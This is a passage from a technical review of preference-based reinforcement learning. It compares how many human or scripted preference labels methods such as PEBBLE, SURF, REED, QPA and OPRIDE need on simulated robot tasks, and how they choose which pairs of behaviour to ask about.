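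The bounds are also pessimistic in that they hold for every reward that fits the labels equally well, whereas training produces a particular one. A network tends to give similar scores to similar inputs, and if that tendency suits the task, it can need far fewer labels than the worst case. Otherwise, the network may learn model B in the door example and still predict every label correctly. The theory of comparisons does not determine which happens, because that depends on the network, how its inputs represent the state, and which segments the teacher saw.

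## Simulations with scripted teachers: how much a given number of labels recovers

Theory gives no usable label budget for a neural reward model, so researchers measure one by experiment, usually in simulation with a scripted teacher. They use scripted teachers mainly because a person's reward function can't be observed, which would leave no true return to score the policy by. Scripted labels also take no human time, and each test needs many repeats because results vary so much between runs. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, tested six methods on one simulated walking task, with five label budgets, six kinds of teacher and ten runs of each combination. These runs required about 670,000 queries in total. At five seconds per query, a person would need more than 900 hours to answer them.

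### The B-Pref benchmark

Early studies mostly used a scripted teacher that always prefers the segment with the higher true return. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic, and built B-Pref in 2021 to test methods on less reliable teachers as well. Its four tasks are Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, in which a robot with two or four legs must learn to walk, and Button Press and Sweep Into, in which a robot arm must press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The tasks are easier because the reward model receives measurements such as joint angles instead of camera images, and because the true reward gives partial credit along the way.

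Lee and colleagues compare normalised returns at a fixed label budget, averaging over the middle half of ten runs to limit the effect of outliers.

A single program plays all six teachers. It computes a weighted return W for each segment, and prefers segment 1 with probability

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[W(\sigma^1)-W(\sigma^2)]}},\qquad W(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t,$$

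where H is the length of the segment and $r_t$ the true reward at step t. It then reverses its answer with probability ε. Each teacher differs from the error-free one, the *oracle*, in a single setting.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always prefers the higher return |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Follows the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer to a random 10% of queries |
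| Skip | Threshold on the better return | Discards the query if both segments are poor |
| Equal | Threshold on the difference | Declares a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of the segment |

Both thresholds are 10% of what an average segment earns under the current policy. If the agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns 30, and the equal teacher declares a tie when two returns differ by less than 3. The myopic teacher gives the last 10 of 50 steps about 65% of the weight.

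The stochastic teacher errs mostly on pairs of trajectories with similar total reward, while the mistake teacher is equally likely to err on any pair. The stochastic teacher's error rate also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the task unchanged but make this teacher almost error-free.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may be that none of these teachers resembles a real person. Researchers still use them as stand-ins for people. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's noise scheme to make its scripted labels more realistic.

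### PEBBLE, the usual starting point

Most later methods modify the algorithm from *PEBBLE* (2021), which changes the training loop of Christiano and colleagues in three ways: it explores before collecting any labels, learns from old experience, and keeps the rewards attached to that experience up to date.

1. For roughly the first 10,000 steps, the agent receives no labels. It earns a reward of log‖s − s′‖ for reaching a state s, where s′ is one of the nearest states in its stored experience (the k-th nearest, for some fixed k). This reward is high in unfamiliar places, so the agent learns to move in many different ways.
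2. The algorithm puts a batch of queries to the teacher and fits the reward model, which consists of three neural networks with outputs between −1 and 1.
3. The algorithm relabels all stored experience, replacing every old reward with the new model's output.
4. The agent trains on the stored experience and keeps adding to it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the label budget runs out. After that, the agent trains on a fixed reward model.

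The exploration phase makes the first queries more useful. An untrained walking robot twitches and falls over, so two segments of its behaviour look similar and the teacher's choice between them reveals little about the reward. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tested PEBBLE without this phase on arm tasks, and this version fell behind the full algorithm early in training.

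The other two changes, off-policy learning and relabelling, work together. Christiano and colleagues used *on-policy* learning, which discards experience after each policy update. This is wasteful but copes well with a reward that keeps changing. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm that trains on the same experience many times. Without relabelling, SAC would learn from rewards produced by different versions of the reward model.

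Lee and colleagues tested how much this pair of changes contributes by giving the older method PEBBLE's exploration phase and its way of choosing queries. PEBBLE still outperformed the older method in most environments, with its largest gains on the arm tasks.

### Fifty labels against five hundred

Metcalf and colleagues compared PEBBLE with four extensions of it. SURF adds pseudo-labels, and RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the reward networks disagree. Meta-Reward-Net adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy performs. Their own method, REED, trains part of the reward model to predict what happens next. Its two variants use different training losses. The table gives the mean normalised return over ten runs with the oracle teacher. Cheetah-run is a third locomotion task, in which a two-legged robot must run fast.

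| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
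| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | failed | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | failed | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | failed | 0.21 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | failed | 0.47 |

These scores average the ratio over all of training, so they depend on how quickly an agent learns as well as on how good its final policy is. Lee and colleagues measured the ratio at the end of training. An agent scores 0.7 here if it learns nothing for the first 30% of training and then matches the agent trained on the true reward, even though its final policy is just as good.

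The figures for Quadruped-walk with 50 labels contain an apparent error. The abstract reports 83% for REED on this task, but the table lists 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net and 0.65 for the better REED variant. The paper's appendix gives 0.83 for contrastive REED, with the same standard deviation that the main table lists for Meta-Reward-Net. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), an earlier version of the work, does too. Most likely the number is in the wrong column of the main table. Swapping the Meta-Reward-Net and contrastive REED entries would raise contrastive REED's average over all ten rows from 0.64 to 0.69 and lower Meta-Reward-Net's from 0.57 to 0.52. The appendix also has oddities, such as the two REED variants having identical means and standard deviations for each of the six teachers on Walker-walk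 with 1,000 labels.

The abstract also states that REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500. Against PEBBLE, this holds on Quadruped-walk, where both of REED's figures, 0.65 and 0.83, exceed PEBBLE's 0.56. On Walker-walk, REED scores 0.66 against 0.74. That difference is within the noise, since the standard deviation between runs is about 0.2, which makes the standard error of the difference close to 0.1. On Cheetah-run, REED scores 0.70 against 0.86, and the appendix reports only 0.77 with 200 labels, so REED probably reduces the number of labels needed on that task by less than a factor of three.

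How much additional labels help depends on the task. On Walker-walk, PEBBLE's score rises from 0.21 at 50 labels to 0.52 at 200, 0.74 at 500 and 0.85 at 1,000, so most of the gain comes early. On Sweep Into, it rises from 0.15 at 2,500 labels to 0.17 at 5,000, 0.28 at 10,000 and 0.53 at 20,000, without levelling off. The table has no row for zero labels, so it is unclear how much of PEBBLE's 0.38 on Quadruped-walk comes from the 50 labels. Some of it may not, because on some offline benchmarks, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, even a constant reward produces a good policy.

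Some of the differences between methods come from the reward network's architecture and have little to do with labels. REED uses a reward network that processes states and actions separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues also gave PEBBLE this network without REED's extra training. On the arm tasks with 2,500 labels, this change alone raised PEBBLE from 0.37 to 0.58 on Button Press and from 0.15 to 0.33 on Sweep Into, both higher than contrastive REED's results. They concluded that the network made no meaningful difference, which fits the walking tasks but not these two arm tasks.

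The reward model's inputs matter even more. When it worked from camera images on Walker-walk, PEBBLE scored 0.11 with both 500 and 1,000 labels, while REED scored between 0.57 and 0.68. The teacher's answers are based on the same true reward either way, so the difficulty for PEBBLE is finding the relevant features in the image.

### What wrong labels cost

Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and the older on-policy method did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. In Metcalf and colleagues' results for PEBBLE, the damage varies by task.

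| Task | Labels | Oracle | Equal | Myopic | Stochastic | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Sweep Into | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Matching the oracle's score takes about twice as many labels from the mistake teacher on Walker-walk (0.76 from 1,000 labels against 0.74 from 500) and on Sweep Into (0.26 from 20,000 against 0.28 from 10,000). This factor of two is roughly what information theory predicts, since a label that is wrong a tenth of the time carries at most 0.53 bits. On Quadruped-walk the factor is four (0.55 from 2,000 labels with mistakes against 0.56 from 500 without), and going from 500 to 2,000 labels with mistakes raises the score only from 0.48 to 0.55. A plausible reason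 is that the cross-entropy loss reacts most strongly to labels that contradict a confident prediction, as a mistake on an obvious pair does.

Cao and colleagues saw a much steeper decline on Button Press, where Meta-Reward-Net's success rate fell from 16% when 10% of the labels were wrong to 2.3% when 15% were wrong.

Ties, by contrast, can help. On Quadruped-walk, Lee and colleagues got better results from the equal and skip teachers than from the oracle. The oracle must pick a winner even when two segments have almost equal returns, and training on that choice pushes the reward model's predicted returns for them apart. From a tie, the model can learn that the returns are close, which it can't learn from an error-free choice between the two segments.

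One remedy for wrong labels is to soften all labels, so that the model aims for a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. Lee and colleagues tried this on Walker-walk with 500 labels from the mistake teacher and found only marginal gains. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to reduce overconfidence. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between two segments widens, so a model with few labels becomes overconfident. With softened labels, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9. In tests with a teacher that made no mistakes, removing the softening from *STAR* lowered the return on Cheetah-run from 714 to 609 with 100 labels.

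Another remedy is to detect and filter out wrong labels, as RIME does. RIME was designed for random mistakes. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) instead tested errors that depended on the behaviour shown, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong. For example, the teacher erred more often when two segments looked alike. With errors of this kind, RIME's performance dropped sharply in some settings, and methods without a filter did better than RIME in most settings. A method that works with B-Pref's mistake teacher may therefore still fail with a person whose errors follow a pattern.

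### When to ask

Asking for all the labels at the start can fail, as Christiano and colleagues found in Pong. Using the oracle teacher, Lee and colleagues tested whether the exact timing matters when queries are spread over training. They compared equal batches with batches that shrink in proportion to T/(T + t) and batches that grow in proportion to (T + t)/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of an episode. With the total fixed, the shrinking schedule starts with twice as many queries per batch as the equal one, and the growing schedule with half as many. Neither gave a large gain over equal batches in most environments, and the choice of which pairs to query made more difference than the timing.

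### The budgets in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not settled on a smaller budget. The table compares the number of labels per run on the B-Pref tasks.

| Task | Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Cao and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 500–2,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500–2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Button Press | 10,000–20,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
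| Sweep Into | 10,000–20,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

Papers from 2026 use no fewer labels on the walking tasks. Li and colleagues use 1,000 labels for Walker-walk and 4,000 for Quadruped-walk. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests on Walker-walk with 500 to 5,000 labels from simulated experts, some of whom systematically give reversed answers.

The budget of 100 labels for Button Press is the most striking change, but experimenters choose the budget, and it need not be enough to learn the task. Bai and colleagues deliberately chose budgets too small for existing methods to match SAC trained on the true reward. On their three arm tasks, which include Button Press and opening a window, PEBBLE averaged 0.36 of SAC's score and STAR averaged 1.00. STAR can match SAC without mastering the tasks, since SAC can fail too. With 100 labels, STAR opened the window in only 65% of trials.

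Cao and colleagues tested how PEBBLE performs with fewer labels on robot-arm tasks. Collecting 50 labels every 5,000 steps uses 5,000 labels over a run of 500,000 steps. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% when they cut each batch to 5 labels (500 in total), and also when they kept batches of 50 but collected them only every 20,000 steps (1,250 in total).

### Relative efficiency, human effort and the reward itself

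Scripted teachers are well suited to ranking methods. If one method reliably achieves a higher true return than another with the same task, teacher and number of labels, it uses those labels better. But the number of labels in such a test understates how many a new task would require. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each environment. In simulation, the experimenter can try many settings and keep those with the highest true return. Someone teaching a robot a new skill has no true return to consult, and each trial of new settings may need fresh labels.

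A label count is also a poor measure of a person's work. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that a person must assess two trajectories for each comparison, so 500 comparisons mean twice as much viewing as 500 ratings of single trajectories. A person may also need to replay a close pair, which is no harder than any other for a scripted teacher to label. People's answers can also lead to worse policies. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two kinds of teacher on seven offline datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, but the gap was larger on one walking dataset, where the score dropped from 108 to 91.

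A high normalised return also does not show that the reward model resembles the true reward. Lee and colleagues plotted both rewards over episodes of a policy trained with PEBBLE and judged them reasonably well aligned. Bai and colleagues made similar plots for STAR. These plots cover only the states that the trained policy visits, so they would miss errors in the reward model elsewhere. B-Pref also keeps the environment the same throughout, and Lee and colleagues say it leaves robustness to different dynamics or starting states largely unexplored.

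## Simulations: choosing which pairs to ask about

In principle, ten labels can single out one of 1,000 candidate rewards, but only if each query splits the remaining candidates roughly in half, which random pairs rarely do. *Active* query selection means choosing pairs that come close to an even split. It is easiest to follow when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features.

### Three queries on a two-feature reward

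Suppose the reward of a car's trajectory depends on its speed and on the distance it keeps from other cars. The reward is w·φ, where φ lists the two features and w the two unknown weights. If ψ is the features of trajectory A minus those of trajectory B, an error-free teacher prefers A exactly when w·ψ is positive. These answers reveal only the direction of w, and before the first query w could point anywhere on a circle.

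1. A is faster than B and keeps the same distance, so ψ = (1, 0). The teacher prefers A. The weight on speed must be positive, which leaves 180° of the circle.
2. A keeps more distance at the same speed, so ψ = (0, 1). The teacher prefers A. Both weights must be positive, which leaves 90°.
3. A is faster but keeps less distance, so ψ = (1, −1). The teacher prefers A. Speed must have the larger weight, which leaves 45°.

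The middle of the remaining range gives weights of about 0.92 and 0.38, and the true direction is at most 22.5° away. A third query in which A was both faster and further from other cars would have been wasted, because every remaining direction predicts the same answer. If ψ points in a random direction, the third query is wasted half the time and the fourth three quarters of the time. Ten well-chosen queries narrow the direction to a range of 0.35°, while ten random queries narrow it to about 33° on average. Reaching 0.35° with random queries would take about 1,000.

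Real teachers make mistakes, so an answer should make some weight vectors less plausible without ruling them out. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a method that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2017. The algorithm keeps 1,000 plausible weight vectors, and after each answer it redraws them, favouring those that made the answer likely. It then looks for the query with the largest value of

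$$\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A\succ B\mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B\succ A\mid w)]\big\}.$$

Each term is the share of the total plausibility, or *volume*, that one of the two possible answers would remove. Taking the smaller term means judging each pair by the less useful of its two answers.

Volume removal has a flaw if P follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The two terms always add up to 1, so the smaller one can be at most ½. A pair of identical trajectories reaches this maximum, since P is ½ whatever the weights are, but the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, cite earlier work that found failure cases of volume removal, and they maximise the expected information gain instead:

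$$\text{gain}=H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[P]\big)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P)\big],$$

where P is short for P(A ≻ B | w) and H is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no answer. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the weights. For identical trajectories, both are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

This rule also favours pairs that differ a lot, since the answer to a close comparison carries little information about the reward.

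### Asking in batches

Both rules require a new search after every answer, while the teacher waits. Bıyık and colleagues mention an earlier user study whose participants raised concerns about the speed. Asking ten questions at a time shortens the wait and lets several people answer in parallel. But the ten pairs with the highest individual scores are often nearly identical, so the second answer adds little to the first.

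Bıyık and Sadigh therefore shortlist the 200 highest-scoring pairs out of 500,000 and thin them out. One of their methods, successive elimination, repeatedly drops the less informative of the two most similar pairs until ten remain. Bıyık and colleagues later used a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items.

The 2018 paper proves that successive elimination with batches of ten needs at most ten times the number of queries guaranteed to be enough when asking one at a time. The proof counts only what the best query in each batch removes, so the actual number of queries should be much lower.

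### Replacing weight vectors with a few networks

A neural reward model has far too many weights for this kind of sampling. Most methods use an ensemble instead, typically three networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Each network m predicts a probability $p_m$ that the teacher will prefer the first segment. With M networks and an average prediction $\bar p$, the usual scores for a pair are

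$$\text{disagreement}=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_m(p_m-\bar p)^2},\qquad \text{entropy}=H(\bar p),\qquad \text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m).$$

The algorithm draws a large number of random pairs, computes one of these scores for each, and puts the highest-scoring pairs to the teacher.

| Predictions of the three networks | Disagreement | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
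| 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

Entropy does not distinguish the first pair, on which the networks make opposite predictions, from the second, to which every network gives roughly even odds. The second pair may just show the same behaviour twice. Disagreement and information gain avoid this problem, but they miss any error that all three networks share. If every network has learned to reward walking up to a door instead of opening it, their predictions agree, and the query that would expose the error scores zero.

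### Queries the current policy can use

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that elaborate selection schemes often did only marginally better than random choice. They argue that these schemes try to improve the reward model everywhere, while the agent needs accurate rewards for what it is doing now. A label on behaviour the agent has abandoned can improve the reward model overall without helping the policy.

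In one simulation, an agent had to cross a flat area to reach a goal, with eight labels in total on five-step segments. Random choice and ensemble disagreement both mostly picked segments from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster when the segments came from its recent behaviour.

Their method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- It picks pairs at random from the latest trajectories, usually the last 10. PEBBLE's pool in the same experiments was the last 100.
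- Half of the experience that the agent trains on comes from these recent trajectories and half from the full store.
- It cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets out of each labelled pair and gives them the same label.

The table shows normalised return at the end of training, averaged over five runs with an error-free scripted teacher. PEBBLE and SURF, which adds pseudo-labels, chose their queries by disagreement.

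| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | 100 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| | 150 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | 140 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

On Walker-walk, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE with 150. The choice of queries explains part of this, since PEBBLE improved greatly on three locomotion tasks when only its query selection was changed to QPA's. QPA did worse when it took 20% or 50% of its queries from the full store of experience. On three robot-arm tasks, QPA's success rates were 5 to 7 percentage points above PEBBLE's, but the standard deviations between runs were mostly around 40 points, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

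An independent test on arm tasks was less favourable to QPA. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on six of these tasks, and each averaged a final success rate of 53%. QPA succeeded far more often at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and far less often at closing a window (26% against 60%). The size of the recent pool may have affected these results. Hu and colleagues used 30 or 60 trajectories on their arm tasks instead of 10, and they point out that a very small pool can contain segments too similar to be worth comparing.

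Hu and colleagues support their method with a bound on the error in the agent's estimate of its current policy's value. If the reward model's average error on the states and actions of that policy is ε, it adds at most ε/(1 − γ) to the error in value, or 100ε at γ = 0.99. The bound covers only the current policy, but to improve, the agent also has to judge actions that it rarely takes.

Hu and colleagues accept that their learned reward may differ from the true one, which is in tension with the goal of reward recovery. They suggest that the learned reward can guide the agent better by discouraging detours more strongly. Normalised return fully reflects that benefit, but the learned reward would score lower on a similarity measure. The result of a relearning test would depend on how the new agent explores. The labels cover the first agent's behaviour from its early attempts to the end of training,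 so the reward model would be reliable for a new agent that learns along a similar path, but might not be for one that explores elsewhere.

Later methods still focus on current behaviour but try to do so less narrowly. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which directly measures how likely the current policy is to produce a segment. This is more precise than going by age, which doesn't reliably show whether a segment is still typical of the policy. Heo and colleagues warn that relying only on such segments makes the guidance too local. The reward model overfits to early labels, and the agent then overestimates how well it will do. PoLiCER therefore uses the agent's value estimates to determine when to reset the reward model and the value function trained on it. Heo and colleagues report that it consistently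 outperformed existing methods on locomotion and arm tasks.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, go further and mix familiar segments with ones unlike the labelled data. They also send the agent to explore rarely visited areas close to its current behaviour, so the unfamiliar segments can show what the policy might do next. This differs from drawing queries from the full store, which hurt QPA, because that store contains mostly the policy's past behaviour. *PB$^2$* (2025) gets variety by training several different policies at once and drawing queries from the recent trajectories of all of them.

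### Acting so as to produce useful pairs

All selection rules depend on what the agent happens to have done. If no segment shows the gripper touching the drawer, no query can ask about it. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, address this with an agent that plans its behaviour partly to learn about the reward. It learns a model of the environment, tries out hundreds of action sequences in that model, and looks for the one with the highest value of

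$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\hat r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big]+\gamma^H\big[\hat Q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big].$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat Q_H$ is the predicted return after the planning horizon H, and the σ terms measure how uncertain the agent is about the reward, the environment's dynamics and the later return. The λ coefficients, which the algorithm tunes during training, set how much uncertainty adds to a plan's score. The agent looks 7 or 11 steps ahead, takes the first action and plans again. Once it has used up the label budget, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

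Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten arm tasks, with budgets from 500 labels for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. Averaged over tasks and over the course of training, its success rate was 76%, compared with 61% for RUNE, 62% for Meta-Reward-Net, and 63% for the same planner without any reward for uncertainty. They also removed one component at a time. The average fell to 69% without UBP2's rule for choosing pairs and to 70% without uncertainty about the dynamics, but only to 75.5% when uncertainty about the reward was left out of the planning.

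The pair-selection rule is therefore important, but why it works is unclear. A pair's score is the ensemble's average predicted probability that the first segment is better, plus the spread of those predictions. In the table of three ensembles above, the pair on which the networks' predictions conflict would score 0.87, while the pair on which all of them are 99% sure would score 0.99. Swapping the segments of the second pair would lower its score to 0.01. Nabail and colleagues describe the rule as favouring segments with high predicted reward, but a pair of such segments would score only about 0.5. Perhaps the rule helps by selecting clear contrasts between good and bad behaviour, which an error-free teacher always labels correctly.

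Selecting pairs by entropy did very badly in the same experiments. On the door-opening task, it gave an average success rate of 0.1%, compared with 69% for UBP2 without its selection rule. The segments were only 10 steps long, so many pairs probably contained two nearly identical segments. Such pairs have the highest possible entropy, but the reward model learns almost nothing from them.

### Ten labels on recorded behaviour

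Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, work offline, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with only 10 labels per task. Like Hu and colleagues, they think it wasteful to improve the reward model in places that do not affect the best policy. Their algorithm trains several reward models on the labels so far, and then trains a value function V on each. It looks for the pair of segments, and the two value functions i and j, with the largest value of

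$$\big|\,[V_i(\sigma^1)-V_j(\sigma^1)]-[V_i(\sigma^2)-V_j(\sigma^2)]\,\big|.$$

Suppose $V_i$ gives the two segments 10 and 4, while $V_j$ gives them 5 and 9. The differences between the functions are 5 and −5, so the score is |5 − (−5)| = 10. The teacher's answer will favour one function over the other. If $V_j$ gave the segments 5 and −1 instead, both differences would be 5 and the score would be 0. Both functions would predict the same answer, so asking would not help choose between them.

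After the last label, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor γ wherever the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain rewards far in the future count for less. Yang and colleagues kept this step fixed and changed only how the queries were chosen. Across seven robot-arm tasks, the average score was 58 with random queries, 57 with ensemble disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Most of the difference came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where the other two rules scored below 30 and OPRIDE's scored nearly 80. Ensemble disagreement may help little with so few labels because the networks still differ mainly in their random initialization.

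OPRIDE's lead over other complete methods depends on the competitor. On ten arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65, compared with 30 for a method that relies on disagreement and 57 for IDRL, an earlier method that also chooses queries by what they reveal about the best policy. On six maze tasks, OPRIDE scored 57 and IDRL scored 53.

Part of the score that OPRIDE reaches with ten labels can be reached without any. Yang and colleagues also trained policies with a reward of zero everywhere. Across the seven tasks in this comparison, these policies averaged 37 and OPRIDE averaged 60. On the object-pushing task, the two scores were 57.5 and 59.1, so the labels made practically no difference. The disagreement-based method scored 10.6 on that task, far worse than no reward, so a few badly used labels can do harm. The labels helped much more on the task of pushing a cup of coffee, where the score rose from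 8 without any reward to 59 with OPRIDE.

OPRIDE needs fewer labels but more computation. It updates its reward models and value functions after each answer, so the teacher again has to wait between questions, though the wait may be tolerable with ten questions in total.

### How much the choice of pairs matters

Two direct comparisons of selection rules seem to differ on whether choosing pairs carefully is worth the effort. Lee and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement or entropy was better than choosing at random on Quadruped, a four-legged robot. Coverage sampling, which picks segments far apart from one another, did no better than random choice. Adikari and colleagues tested entropy on a version of the Cheetah task with two scripted teachers that had different preferences. Entropy consistently did better than random choice, but only modestly.

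Adikari and colleagues found that segment length had a larger effect. They gave the learner 300 labels per teacher on segments of 50, 35 or 1 steps. Agents trained with shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, and agents trained with 50-step segments overtook them. Adikari and colleagues conclude that how much behaviour each query covers matters significantly more than which segments it contains.

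In both results, choosing pairs by uncertainty helps, but the size of the benefit differs. One likely reason is that LEMUR draws its pairs from the varied movements of the initial exploration phase. Random pairs from this pool are already informative, and the pool does not contain the segments that matter to the current policy, so no selection rule can pick them out. LEMUR's standard reward model is also a single network per teacher, so its entropy score cannot separate pairs the network has learned little about from pairs whose segments really are about equally good. Informative pairs may also be rarer among Quadruped's random movements than among Cheetah's, because Quadruped has 12 action dimensions in the standard versions of these tasks and Cheetah has 6.

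The comparison between segment length and selection method is also uneven, because going from 50 steps to 1 is a drastic change, while random and entropy-based selection are both reasonable choices. At 300 labels, a teacher sees 30,000 steps of behaviour with 50-step segments and only 600 with single steps. The extra steps don't matter for a scripted teacher, but a person would have to watch them all. A comparison at equal viewing time could favour shorter segments, until they become too short to judge.

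### Pairs that are hard for a person to judge

Selection rules score a pair by how much its label would reveal, assuming the teacher can give one. Ni and colleagues point out that an uncertain pair may include a segment in which the robot hardly moves. Such a pair contributes little to learning the task, and a person may well label it wrongly. Two segments in which the arm takes nearly the same path are also hard for a person to compare, though not for a scripted teacher.

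Information gain partly accounts for this, because it is low for pairs with close returns. But it is calculated as if difficulty depended only on the gap in returns. A pair can also be hard to judge because the decisive moment is brief, or because the two segments start in very different situations. Bıyık and colleagues address the second problem by requiring both trajectories in a query to start from the same state.

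SENIOR directly selects pairs that are easy to compare. From a random set of pairs, it first keeps those in which the gripper moves around most, measured by how thinly its positions are spread over space. Among these, it picks the pairs in which the main directions of movement differ most. As printed, the formula for this second step uses principal components, whose sign is arbitrary, so it may treat two identical movements as opposites. SENIOR also rewards the agent for visiting places that are common in the labelled segments but that it has seldom visited.

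On the six arm tasks, adding SENIOR raised the average final success rate from 53% to 86% for PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% for Meta-Reward-Net. These gains combine the effects of better queries and better exploration. They cannot come from easier labelling, because Ni and colleagues used a scripted teacher that always prefers the higher return. Any benefit from sparing people hard comparisons would be additional, and measuring it would require human labels.

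## Simulations: learning from experience nobody has labelled

The teacher sees only a small part of what the agent does, however well the algorithm chooses its queries. In the experiments of Metcalf and colleagues, a Walker-walk run lasted 500,000 steps. Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 of them, or 1%. The other 99% is already stored and requires no work from the teacher, but it shows only how the robot moves. The same torques would produce the same movements even if the teacher wanted the opposite. Any method that learns about the reward from these recordings must therefore assume some link between movement and reward, for example that segments that look alike deserve the same label.

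### Pseudo-labels and cropping

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, assume that the reward model is right when it is confident. Their method changes how PEBBLE trains its reward model:

1. The algorithm draws random pairs of segments from the stored experience. It takes ten unlabelled pairs for each labelled one, or 100 if the label budget is below 1,000.
2. The reward model predicts the winner of each pair. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold (0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task), the pair receives a pseudo-label naming that winner. Otherwise the algorithm ignores the pair for now.
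3. The algorithm cuts a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps out of each 60-step segment and keeps the label. The two crops in a pair have the same length, because the model compares total rewards, but they can start at different points.
4. The reward model trains on batches with four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. The algorithm recomputes the pseudo-labels at every training step.

On the window-opening task, SURF with 400 labels did as well as SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. Adding random noise to the states, another common way to augment training data, made PEBBLE worse.

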